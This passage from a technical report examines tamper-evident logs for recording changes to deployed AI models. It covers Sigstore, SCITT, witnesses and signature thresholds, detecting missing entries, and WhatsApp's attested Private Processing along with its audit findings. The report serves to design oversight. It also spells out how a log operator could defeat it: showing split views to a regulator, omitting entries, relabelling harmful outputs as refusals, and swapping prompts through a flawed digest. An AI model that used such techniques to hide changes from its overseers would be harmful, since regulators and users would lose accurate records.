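If the score in entry 2 really was wrong, the developer corrects it in a new entry 8, which names entry 2 and explains the error. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard for logs of signed statements, allows an issuer to supersede an earlier statement with a later one about the same subject. Other issuers can add corrections of their own.

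Adding a correction does not invalidate the old entry's inclusion proof. A user who receives entry 2 with a valid proof cannot tell from the proof that entry 8 exists. Software that displays a logged score must therefore check for later entries on the same subject, but an ordinary Merkle tree has no short proof that there are none. The simplest remedy is for a monitor to keep an index of corrections, though users then have to rely on the monitor.

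The standard lets an operator remove entries in only one case. If someone steals the key an operator uses to sign its proofs, the operator can cut the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. To anyone who holds a checkpoint from after that point, this looks the same as rewriting history, and a dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft to justify it. An operator that cuts back its log should publish the discarded entries with its explanation, so that readers can see what was removed.

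### A log in the style of Certificate Transparency

The most direct way to build a log of AI changes is to copy the design of the web's certificate logs, with one operator and one Merkle tree. When a certificate log accepts a submission, it returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise to include the certificate. Browsers can accept that promise immediately, and anyone who holds it can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator cannot supply one, the promise is evidence of misconduct. A signed timestamp would likewise let an AI developer deploy an emergency prompt without waiting for the tree to update.

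The operator also has to decide whose entries to accept. Certificate logs take submissions from anyone, but only for certificates that lead back to an authority the log recognises, so that people can't fill the log with junk. An AI log could similarly accept entries only from registered developers and auditors, but a developer that runs the log could use this rule to reject an unwelcome audit.

### Signing open models with Sigstore

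Sigstore is a public service for signing software, and people already use it for AI models. Its log, Rekor, is a Merkle tree of signatures. A publisher computes a digest for every file in the model's folder and records each file's path and digest in a manifest. The publisher then signs in with an account such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the account to a new signing key. The publisher signs the manifest with that key and sends the signature to Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof to publish alongside the model. Publishers don't have to store a long-lived key, which is often the hardest part of signing.

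Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates that deleting the configuration file from a signed IBM model makes verification fail. The signature covers the whole folder, so a user also cannot mix signed files from different versions without noticing.

Reading the files takes most of the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Computing the digest of the 30-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B folder took about one second. The 2.3-terabyte Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, partly because its files did not fit in the machine's memory. Signing and logging added about half a second for either model. Checking a signature and its proof took about 6 milliseconds on top of recomputing the digest, and required no connection to the log.

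Google announced the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025. Exposing a split view requires witnesses or users to compare checkpoints, so Google's claim that logging the signatures makes split views impossible is too strong. The library also lets publishers sign with an ordinary key and skip Rekor, so a signed model may not be logged.

Adoption of signing was poor before this. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 finding that fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way. The main public index of Python packages had a similar experience with optional signatures and eventually dropped them, partly because nobody could verify a significant portion of those it had. Maven Central, an index of Java packages, required publishers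 to sign their packages.

Since April 2025, the progress has come from sites that sign on the publisher's behalf. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a common format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA now uses it to sign every model it hosts itself in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, describes a prototype on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. These projects show that signing can be effortless for publishers, but they don't show how many models on other sites are signed or how many users check the signatures. Experience with packages suggests that a log of AI changes will stay mostly empty if entries are optional and take effort.

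Sigstore's method for models suits entries 0 and 4 of Model A's log, which concern weight files, but the other entries need a more general format. Google and its partners plan to extend signing to model cards and evaluation results.

### SCITT, a general standard for signed statements

The standard by Birkholz and colleagues defines such a format. It comes from SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. In May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues chose not to use SCITT because it was at an early stage and not considered suitable for production. The IETF published the SCITT architecture as a Proposed Standard in June 2026.

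In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement that names the issuer and the subject, and sends it to a log operator. The operator checks the signature, applies its acceptance rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. An issuer can register the same statement with several operators and attach all the receipts. If a statement is too large or sensitive to hand over, the issuer can sign its digest instead.

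This fits Model A well. The developer and the auditor would be separate issuers making statements about the same subject, and a reader could collect both statements and decide whom to believe. The operator must also record its acceptance rules in the log. If an operator refuses an auditor's report, the auditor can compare the refusal with these rules and try another operator.

SCITT requires that nobody can delete, alter or reorder statements and that everyone with access sees the same sequence, but it lets each operator choose how to ensure this, including which data structure to use. Two logs that follow the standard can therefore give quite different protection against split views. The order of entries may also mislead, because a developer can sign a statement in March and register it in May.

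On 23 November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the specification for SCITT's programming interface as awaiting final editing, along with 39 related drafts by individuals. About half of those drafts were on AI. Most of the AI drafts concern the actions of AI agents, but one covers releases of model weights and another covers the criteria that an evaluator fixes before running a test. Anyone can submit a draft, so the list shows interest in logging AI systems but not agreement on how to do it.

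### Atlas and the making of a model

Entries 0 and 4 identify Model A's 16-bit and 8-bit weights, but the digests do not show that the developer made the second file from the first. Atlas, a prototype from Intel, is meant to fill this kind of gap. Its software computes digests of every input and output of each stage of a model's production, and runs the stage inside secure hardware that signs a record of what happened (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). Each record includes the digests of the records behind its inputs, so a reader can trace a finished model back to its data. A modified version of Rekor stores the records.

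In tests that fine-tuned two fairly small models, BERT and a model that ranks search results, training time rose by less than 8%. Larger models are harder because they train on graphics processors and similar chips, for which hardware attestation was less mature, according to the paper.

Atlas also has a weakness as a public log. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log operator is honest and that the model's producer may not be, yet they expect some producers to run their own logs. These assumptions conflict when the producer is also the operator, so outsiders would still need to save and compare checkpoints.

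### Public blockchains

A public blockchain has no single operator, but it is slower and costs more per record. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait about an hour before treating a record as settled. Each record also carries a fee that rises with demand.

A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the log elsewhere and putting only its root on the blockchain, perhaps once a day. One 32-byte digest then covers the whole log, however long it is. Spoczynski and colleagues similarly suggest keeping signatures and proofs on a distributed ledger and large files in ordinary storage. One draft on the IETF's list describes proofs of time anchored in Bitcoin.

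A root in a dated block is good evidence that every entry beneath it existed by then, which the operator's own checkpoint cannot establish. An operator could still create a split view by publishing the roots of two different logs, so readers need to know beforehand which account to follow and to treat a second series of roots as a sign of fraud. The blockchain also preserves only the digest, so entry 2 cannot be recovered if the operator deletes it and nobody else has a copy.

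| Design | Who has to be honest | Main cost | Delay | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency-style log | The operator, unless outsiders compare checkpoints | Running the log | Promise at once, proof later | While the operator or others keep copies |
| Sigstore | The sign-in provider, certificate authority and log operator | Computing digests of large files | About half a second after that | Signatures stay in Rekor; the publisher keeps the model |
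| SCITT | At least one operator the reader trusts | Depends on the operator | A receipt may come after registration | Depends on the operator |
| Atlas | The log operator and the hardware maker | Up to 8% more training time in tests | A record at the end of each stage | Prototype only |
| Public blockchain | Enough of the network | A fee for each record | About an hour on Bitcoin | Very long for digests; full entries usually live elsewhere |

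For a log like Model A's, the best choice is a Merkle tree run by one operator, with entries in SCITT's format, because the volume is small and several parties need to make statements about the same system. Publishing the tree's root on a blockchain each day is worth the fee mainly when the developer runs the log, since outsiders then have the most reason to want a date the developer does not control.

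## Catching missing entries and conflicting copies of the log

A log operator can supply a valid proof every time someone asks and still deceive people in two ways. In a *split view*, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different readers. In an *omission*, a change never enters the log.

Suppose the developer of Model A runs the log and does not want the regulator to learn that it loosened the safety filter on 12 March. It builds one tree in which entry 3 records the filter's raised threshold, and another in which entry 3 records a minor change to the sampling settings. It sends checkpoints for the true tree to business customers, who might notice the looser filter, and checkpoints for the false tree to the regulator. Both trees hold eight entries and grow only at the end. The regulator can request consistency proofs every day without finding an error, because each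 proof compares the regulator's new checkpoint only with the regulator's old ones.

### Comparing checkpoints

A customer and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing checkpoints, which engineers call *gossip*. They would find two different roots for a log of size 8, both signed by the developer, which would prove misconduct. If their checkpoints had different sizes, they would ask the developer for a consistency proof between them, and the developer could not produce one. A handful of regulators, auditors and large customers could compare checkpoints by email.

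In the web's certificate system, gossip remains an academic proposal. Users' software would have to exchange checkpoints in the background, and an attacker who controls someone's internet connection can block the exchange. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses an automated protocol checker to test whether the web's logs expose everyone responsible for a false certificate and nobody innocent. They do so only if the log is honest. Adding gossip does not remove that condition. Comparing checkpoints would not reveal a certificate that a log promised to include and then left out of every version. An auditing scheme in Chrome does remove the condition. Users who opt in send Google the signed timestamps they have received, and Google checks that the logs include the certificates.

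Browsers could make this check themselves, but asking a log about a certificate reveals to the log which site the user is visiting. None of the browsers Treitz examined makes the check.

### How a witness works

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for public logs, describes how witnesses compare checkpoints before users rely on them. Suppose a witness last signed Model A's log at size 6. The operator sends it the checkpoint for size 8, the old size and a proof that the log at size 8 is consistent with the log at size 6. The witness checks the operator's signature, confirms that 6 matches its own record and verifies the proof. It then stores the new checkpoint and returns its own timestamped signature.

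If the operator later submits a different version of the log at size 8, the witness refuses to sign because the roots differ. It may keep the request, since the operator's signature on it could be evidence of misconduct. The witness must check and store each checkpoint as a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could reset its record to the smaller of the two sizes, and it might then sign a conflicting version.

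A witness keeps only one checkpoint per log and never reads the entries, so it costs very little to run. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a small public directory of encryption keys and found that they delayed new entries by less than a second.

The witness's signature also includes the time, which the operator's checkpoint does not. If monitors don't check this time, an operator could hide recent entries from them by repeatedly sending an old checkpoint, which would pass every other check. Valsorda's first version had this weakness, and he suggests fixing it with about fifteen lines of code that check the witnesses' timestamps. The timestamps also give outsiders who trust the witnesses a date that the developer does not control.

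### How many signatures to require

Suppose Model A's log has five witnesses, and users' software accepts a checkpoint if three of them have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness never does this, so the operator cannot get both checkpoints accepted without help from a dishonest witness.

Requiring signatures from three of five witnesses does not stop an operator with one witness on its side from presenting two conflicting versions of the log. The dishonest witness signs both versions. The operator shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two, so each version gets the three signatures it needs.

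In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, two conflicting checkpoints must share at least 2k − n signers. The rule resists f dishonest witnesses if that overlap is too large for them to fill:

`2k − n > f`

The table applies this to five witnesses. Its last column assumes that each witness is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Minimum overlap | Dishonest witnesses resisted | Witnesses that can be offline | Time each year without enough signatures |
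|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 18 days |

During an outage, users can still check old entries, but their software will not accept new ones. An emergency prompt would have to wait or go live without an accepted entry.

Dishonest witnesses can also cause an outage by refusing to sign. On the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log system for signatures, Möller worked out how many signatures a log needs to withstand both kinds of attack. To stay safe whenever enough honest witnesses remain to satisfy the rule, the log must require signatures from more than two-thirds of its witnesses. It therefore needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one dishonest one. Requiring five signatures from eight witnesses lets a log keep running when three refuse to sign, but protects it against only one who signs conflicting versions.

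Monitors can require more signatures than users do. In Valsorda's example, users of a log accept 3 signatures out of 10, so monitors need to see 8, because 3 and 8 add up to more than 10 and the two groups of signers must overlap. For Model A, users could accept three signatures out of five while monitors required four. An operator with one dishonest witness could still get three signatures on each of two versions, but neither version could reach four. Monitors would see that the log had stalled and investigate. This is a better compromise than making users wait for four signatures, though the witness specification does not yet define how monitors should collect the additional ones.

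The formula treats every witness as independent, but real witnesses may not be. Google's TrustFabric team built a small open-source device, the ArmoredWitness, and gave fifteen to custodians. Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring signatures from eight of them. Möller replied that an attacker would then need to compromise only the log and one device. He still considered the rule a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack was probably through the devices' software updates and might compromise all fifteen at once. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that the whole network depends on TrustFabric's reputation alone, so the fifteen devices amount to one witness for anyone worried about TrustFabric.

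### Witnesses operating in 2025 and 2026

Log operators can already get witnesses for free. The Witness Network keeps an open list of logs, and participating witnesses add the listed logs automatically. However, few of these witnesses come with much of a reliability guarantee. In April 2026, Google offered staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and development witnesses that it advised people not to rely on for any reason. Its production witness was still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a service that does not call an engineer when a fault occurs.

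Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, which also runs the directory. Two pairs of witnesses may have only one member in common (2 × 2 − 3 = 1), so a single dishonest witness that signs conflicting copies of the log is enough to defeat the rule. Geomys could therefore in principle produce a split view without help. This is acceptable in a demonstration, but in a log of AI changes, a developer's own witness should not count towards the total.

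Sigsum has gone further towards regular use. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes its first built-in production policy, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis each run one witness, but all three have the same parent company, which Rudberg concedes is a weakness. WhatsApp has relied on a single outside party, Cloudflare, to countersign the states of its key directory (Meunier and Galicer, *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*).

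An AI log should therefore have some witnesses of its own. Rival developers would be good candidates, since they have little reason to help a competitor cheat. Universities, auditors and regulators in different countries could join them.

### Changes that never reach the log

Witnesses cannot detect a change that nobody submitted. If the developer had never logged the looser filter, everyone would see the same seven entries and all five witnesses would honestly sign them. Evidence of the missing entry has to come from outside the log.

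The most reliable remedy is for users' software to refuse anything that has no log entry. Browsers do this with certificates. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency, explains that they require signed timestamps from more than one log in case a certificate authority and a log operator collude. The Go programming language's download tool is stricter and checks an inclusion proof for every package. Software that loads open model weights could do the same. An app that sends questions to Model A cannot check which weights and filters will handle them, so it would first need trustworthy evidence of the running configuration. Until that evidence is available, large customers and cloud companies could require logging in their contracts.

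Refusing anything unlogged makes the logs a point of failure. Feisty Duck points out in its newsletter that certificate authorities used to issue certificates independently, but now cannot issue any if too few logs respond. It had seen no global outage from this cause. An AI developer would face the same constraint, possibly while trying to withdraw a dangerous update.

Another remedy is to number the changes and compare the count with a second source. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records policy decisions about AI requests and rejects any set of records with a gap in its numbering. This exposes the loss of a numbered record, but not a change that never received a number. To catch that, someone outside the developer has to keep a separate count. Model A's log shows four changes since launch, in entries 3, 4, 5 and 7. If the cloud company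 that hosts the model counted five, the developer would have to explain the fifth.

An outside party has to record the size of the developer's log regularly. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a tool that chains together records of what AI agents do. To expose later deletions, an outside party has to store the number of records and the latest digest at intervals. These stored values would not reveal events that the operator never recorded.

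Whistleblowers can also reveal a missing entry. An employee might leak a deployment record containing the configuration digest from the day the filter changed. Anyone could then search the log's few entries and confirm that the digest is absent, and the developer could not add a backdated entry for it. Outside tests might also show a shift in Model A's behaviour on a day with no entry, but this would be weaker evidence because such tests can raise false alarms.

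### Counting attempts and outcomes

In January 2026, a Tokyo organisation proposed a way to detect missing records by arithmetic. VeritasChain Standards Organization's *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026) introduces software that records every request to a generative AI system before the safety check, and then records whether the system produced content, refused or failed. In any period, the totals must satisfy this equation:

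`attempts = generated + refused + errors`

VeritasChain calls the equation a "completeness invariant" and presents it as a way to detect missing or manipulated records. Suppose the system logs 1,000 attempts in an hour, generates content for 900, refuses 80 and fails on 20. If the operator deletes the record of one harmful image, the log shows 1,000 attempts but only 999 outcomes, and the check fails. But if the operator also deletes the record of the attempt, both sides equal 999 and the check passes.

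The operator can also relabel the harmful image as a refusal, or invent fifty requests and fifty refusals to improve its apparent safety record, and the equation will still balance. An honest operator can fail the check if a request arrives just before the hour ends and has no outcome yet. The equation can catch crashes and clumsy deletions, but it can't show that the records are complete.

Recording the attempt first would help if the operator sent the record to someone else before anyone knew the outcome. For example, the system could send each user a signed receipt before answering. Beshane notes that a user who keeps such a receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record. However, a user who has obtained an illegal image is unlikely to come forward with the receipt.

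Auditors could use undercover accounts instead and check that each of their own requests appears in the log. If an operator left out 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator left out only harmful requests that got past the safety filter, the auditor would first have to get some past it.

### Who reads the entries

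A monitor has to download the whole log because, as transparency.dev explains, an ordinary log cannot prove that it has returned every entry matching a search. An operator's search page could therefore leave out the incriminating one. Downloading eight entries is easy, but the monitor also has to recognize a bad entry. Only the owner of a web address knows which certificates for it are bad, whereas anyone can check Go's package log to make sure that no version of a package has two different digests.

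An AI log benefits from as many checks like Go's as possible. Anyone can confirm that the "old" configuration digest in each entry matches the "new" digest in the previous configuration change. A monitor could also raise an alarm automatically when a configuration, such as the one Model A has run since its rollback, goes untested for two weeks. Only someone with inside knowledge can check other claims, so the log should name a person or organisation able to check each type of entry.

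On the web, monitoring has been less thorough than the design assumes. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) reports that Cloudflare's alerts are on for more than 650,000 customer domains, but this figure doesn't show how many people read them. Certificates renew up to about six times a year, and Cloudflare used to send an alert for each renewal, including those it had arranged itself. One customer admitted to having stopped reading the alerts before turning them off on every site. Renewals will become more frequent as the maximum certificate lifetime falls to 47 days by 2029.

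Cloudflare fixed this by suppressing alerts for certificates it had ordered itself, a change that its *Changelog* (2026) dates to 13 August. The company now records a digest of each certificate's public key before ordering the certificate, and sends no alert if the key in the log matches. Monitors of AI logs could similarly compare new entries with the changes a customer expects and send alerts only for entries that don't match.

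An alert also needs to reach someone who will act on it. When outsiders found the unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before noticing a third on a public mailing list.

### How certificate logs have failed

Most failures of certificate logs have been accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log, and attributes only one to a security breach. In six cases, a log never included certificates that its operator had promised to include. In four, a log signed inconsistent checkpoints, which is also what an operator attempting a split view would do. One operator had reused a log's key for a test log, and another had connected a test log to its production system. Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

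He recommends that logs stop issuing promises and reply only once they have signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the entry. He also recommends storing the data in files that never change instead of a database, and using software that detects reused keys. These measures would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures. They suit AI logs well, since an operator with a few entries a day can return an inclusion proof within a second or so, fast enough even for an emergency prompt.

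A stolen key is harder to recover from. The thief can sign any checkpoint, but honest witnesses will still refuse one that contradicts what they signed before. They will also refuse if the legitimate operator tries to cut the log back to a point before the theft, so the operator has to open a new log under a new name and key. The old checkpoints, dated by the witnesses, show what the log held before the cut, so an operator could not invent a theft to remove an awkward entry without trace.

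In *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (2022), Ayer describes how an attacker could exploit the closing of a log by getting a genuine timestamp from it just before it shuts down and forging another with a key stolen from a retired log. Browsers might accept the certificate even though no monitor had time to see it. An operator should therefore stop accepting entries well before taking a log offline. In 2025, DigiCert asked for advice about a log with 1.25 billion entries, more than it had ever tested its software for. The reply in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025) was to make the log read-only until every certificate in it had expired.

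AI records have no expiry date, so somebody has to keep them indefinitely. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a log's planned closure, which went smoothly. Google had measured the log's availability at 100%, and anyone can now download and share its archive.

### Choosing the operator

Witnesses limit any operator's ability to alter past entries, so the choice of operator mainly affects whose entries get in and whether the log survives.

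| Operator | Independence | Cost | If it fails or loses its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None; it can refuse an unwelcome audit | Lowest | The log may disappear with the company, and the developer decides whether to disclose a theft |
| Contractor | Partial; the developer pays it and can replace it | A regular fee | Another contractor can continue from a copy, but the client may press for silence about a theft |
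| Regulator | High towards developers, low towards its government | Public money and slow procurement | The law can require an archive and disclosure, but one failure may affect every developer it covers |
| Consortium | High, if no member dominates | Highest; several systems and agreed rules | Other members' logs continue while the group replaces the failed one |

The best arrangement for Model A is to put each entry in two logs, one run by the developer or its contractor and the other by an organisation the developer cannot dismiss. Auditors would submit their reports to both, so if one operator refused a report, the two logs would differ. Browsers similarly require timestamps from two different operators. When Google announced the retirement of one of DigiCert's logs in May 2020, DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) assured customers that their certificates would keep working and that the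 company's three other logs ran on separate infrastructure.

Someone also needs the power to reject a badly run log. On the web, browser makers have this power. The policy announced in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2026) requires operators to keep their logs reliably online and add entries on time, and Mozilla can disqualify any log to protect its users. For AI logs, regulators or large customers would have to refuse entries from badly run logs.

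## Tying a log entry to the running software with secure hardware

Before sending a question, the app for Model A needs evidence of which configuration will handle it. Some processors can supply this evidence by computing a digest of the software they start and signing it with a key that the developer does not hold. The app can then refuse to send the question to any machine whose software is not in the log.

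WhatsApp and Apple both run AI services this way to keep users' data from whoever runs the servers. The same evidence also shows which logged version handled a request.

### How a processor vouches for its software

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who administer it. WhatsApp uses a kind made by the chipmaker AMD, in which the isolated part is a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer. The program that manages virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can ordinarily read and change everything inside them. AMD's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and blocks the hypervisor's attempts to alter that memory. An *attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running inside the TEE.

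Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated on 20 October 2026, describes the process in detail. In outline:

1. When the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip computes a digest of the first software to load: the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up options. This digest is the *measurement*.
2. That software contains a digest of the remaining system files and checks them before using them. A loader among those files then checks the application, the model and the prompts against their own log entries.
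3. A user's phone connects and sends a random number.
4. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for the connection. It collects the random number, the chip's certificates and the proofs of logging into a bundle.
5. The security processor signs a report with a key unique to that chip.
6. The phone checks the report and the bundle. If everything is in order, it sends the message, encrypted so that only the virtual machine can read it.

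In simplified form, the report is:

`report = Sign( M ‖ V ‖ Hash(K) ‖ Hash(B) )`

M is the measurement, V the version numbers of the chip's firmware, K the virtual machine's new public key and B the bundle. The phone first checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and that V is recent enough. It then checks that B contains its own random number, since a different number would mean that somebody was replaying an old report. It also checks that K matches the key that secures the connection. Without this check, a dishonest operator could pass on a genuine report from one machine while reading the messages on another. Finally, the phone checks that M has a valid proof of logging. If any check fails, it closes the connection without sending anything.

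The developer of Model A could use this method if it ran all seven parts of the served system inside such environments. If it had then tried to loosen the safety filter on 12 March without making entry 3, the loader would have found no log entry for the file containing the new threshold, and the service would not have started. This is the closest equivalent an AI service has to a browser refusing unlogged certificates. The method works only if every setting that matters is in a file that the hardware or the loader measures.

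### WhatsApp Private Processing

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their unread messages or suggest wording, without giving Meta access to the messages. The phone connects to a machine called the orchestrator, which passes the request to other machines. At the time of the 2025 security reviews, one of these ran the model that wrote the summary and another ran a model that checked it against Meta's standards. The phone verifies the orchestrator, which verifies the other machines. Requests pass through a relay that hides the user's network address and is run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Meta therefore cannot easily direct a particular user to a doctored machine, and would have to expose many others to a doctored version as well.

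Before Meta puts a new version into service, it sends the version's digest to Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds a time and a sequence number, signs the result and lists it in a log that anyone can query. WhatsApp's app contains Cloudflare's public key and rejects software without a valid signature. The log has twelve categories, called namespaces, which cover the system images, the applications, the model, the prompts, the thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics that the model can use. Entries 3 and 5 of Model A's log, which record the filter threshold and the new prompt, would each fit one of these namespaces.

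Outsiders can examine less. In 2025, reviewers expected Meta to release the software images to anyone who accepted its terms, but Meta now promises them to "eligible researchers". The log shows only digests of model weights and prompts, so an outsider can see from it that a prompt changed, but not how. The 2025 reviews describe an arrangement in which outside companies could inspect the weights and prompts themselves under confidentiality agreements, whereas Meta now says it keeps these files private and maintains them internally.

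This division suits a privacy system, where the main danger is code that copies messages elsewhere. A log of AI changes needs nearly the opposite division, because a model's behavior depends mostly on its weights and prompts, which WhatsApp withholds.

WhatsApp also offers evidence about a particular answer, which the disclosure of Claude Fable's hidden safeguard could not provide. Users can switch on reports that record each request with the hardware's attestation, Cloudflare's signature and the digests of the files involved. The reports cover every protected machine that processed the data. A user of Model A with such a report could later prove which logged configuration had handled a question. WhatsApp's reports are off by default, so most users will not have one when a dispute begins.

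### What the reviewers found in the log

Meta hired two security companies to examine the system before launch. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and to running machines. They assumed an attacker who worked at Meta and could physically reach the servers. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, report 28 problems, 8 of them of high severity. By August, Meta had fully fixed 16 and partly fixed 4. The remaining 8 were of low or informational severity. Six of the 28 directly concern the log or the value of what it records:

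| Problem | Severity | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| File names missing from the digest | Low | Unresolved |
| App accepted proofs from test logs | High | Resolved |
| Old versions never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| A failed check did not stop the service | Low | Resolved |
| Nobody outside could rebuild the images from source | High | Partly resolved |
| The log relied on one honest party | Informational | Unresolved |

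The first problem affected folders of private files, such as prompts. Meta's software computed the digest of each file's contents, put these digests in the alphabetical order of the file names, and computed one digest of them all. It left out the names themselves, so two different folders could have the same digest:

```
Folder in the log
  summarize_long_conversations.json     LONG PROMPT
  summarize_short_conversations.json    SHORT PROMPT

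Altered folder
  ignored.json                          LONG PROMPT
  summarize_long_conversations.json     SHORT PROMPT

Digest of either folder
  SHA256( SHA256("LONG PROMPT") ‖ SHA256("SHORT PROMPT") )
```

With the altered folder, the system would summarise long conversations using the prompt for short ones, and every check would pass. An engineer could also log a folder containing a harmful file with a name that the system ignores, then rename the file after the reviewers had skipped it. Sigstore's method for signing models avoids this because it records each file's path along with its digest.

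The opening summary of the Trail of Bits report lists this problem as resolved, but the finding itself and the final list of fixes mark it unresolved. Meta replied that private files cannot introduce code that runs. That reply addresses the most serious attack in the report, which uses a renamed file to take over the machine, but not the swapped prompts, which change a model's behavior without new code.

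The second problem arose because Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs with few access controls and no monitoring. The app checked Cloudflare's signature but not which log it came from. An engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log and deployed it, and phones would have accepted it. The first fix limited the app to a set of trusted namespaces. Meta now has a separate policy for each service, so when the app connects to an orchestrator, it accepts only an orchestrator's proof.

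Logged versions also never expired. Even if Meta fixed a vulnerability in an image, an insider could still run the old version, and phones would trust it because it was in the log. NCC Group, the other company, found the same problem and said that a fix to the app could take up to three months to reach users' phones. System images now expire after weeks and models after months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours.

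Expiry dates are compatible with an append-only log because the entry stays and only the permission to run that version lapses. Model A also needs a way to end that permission. When the developer restored the old prompt on 22 April, the prompt from entry 5 was still in the log. Unless entry 7 also withdrew it, some machines could keep using it and the app would accept them. Expiry also depends on the machine having the correct date, which is hard to ensure when a malicious hypervisor can set its clock. Meta first had the phone send its own time with the request. Its virtual machines now also get an authenticated time from the network when they start, then count forward with a timer that the hypervisor cannot change.

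The fourth problem came from a mistake in a configuration file. Meta had set the check on private files to run before the main service, but had not made the service depend on the result. When the reviewers altered a logged file, the check reported an error and the service started anyway. NCC Group found a similar mistake in the app, which verified a proof of logging if it received one but continued if it received none. This exception was already marked for removal in a code comment. Meta fixed both mistakes. Neither would show up in normal use, so developers need tests that deliberately omit or alter proofs.

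The last problem in the table is the most important for anyone copying the design. Cloudflare signs each state of the log separately, with no link to the previous state and no consistency proofs, so two researchers must compare every signed state to check whether they have seen the same history. Hess and colleagues concluded that Meta and Cloudflare could together rewrite the past, even if both had been honest until then. They recommended including each state's digest in the next, and eventually using a Merkle tree. Meta answered that an attack would need two companies to collude, and that later versions would not depend on trusting any third party. More than a year later, a footnote in Meta's paper still describes the log as simple, without a Merkle tree.

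NCC Group's review took 115 person-days and found 21 problems, of which Meta fixed 16. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, objected that Meta's documents called a mere signature an "inclusion proof". The difference matters to users because a real inclusion proof ties an entry to a checkpoint that others can hold, whereas Cloudflare's signature shows only that Cloudflare signed. They also noted that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta but none with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to collusion is damage to the two companies' reputations. They suggested depositing the private files with a third party, which could later establish exactly what had been running if anyone raised a concern. This would be a sensible addition to a log like Model A's, where prompts may be confidential but auditors may need them years later.

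### Inputs that the hardware did not measure

An attestation can be genuine and still mislead, because software also responds to data that the measurement does not cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives two examples in which the measurement would still have matched the log. WhatsApp's virtual machines read a settings file after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider could add one line to that file to make the system load a malicious program, which could then copy every message. The virtual machines also accepted the hypervisor's description of the available hardware, so a malicious hypervisor could describe a fake device with permission to read and write the protected memory.

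Meta now restricts the settings to a fixed list of names and short values without special characters, and includes the digest of the hardware description in the measurement. Bakos Lang and colleagues examined what appears to be the same settings file, noticed that it contained network addresses and port numbers nobody could verify, and rated the problem as low severity. Trail of Bits gave it a high rating after seeing that the file could load code. A single competent review may therefore miss how serious a gap is, which is a reason to commission more than one.

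Several of the checks in the phone's list were missing or ineffective at first. The early system put no random number in its reports, so anyone who broke into one protected machine once could have copied its report and keys and used them indefinitely to impersonate the service from anywhere. The app checked the firmware version using the number in the report instead of the one in AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. The virtual machines also switched on the security mode of their graphics processors without verifying that the processors were genuine, so an engineer could have inserted a fake one that recorded the data. Hess and colleagues rated all three problems high severity, and Meta fixed them before launch.

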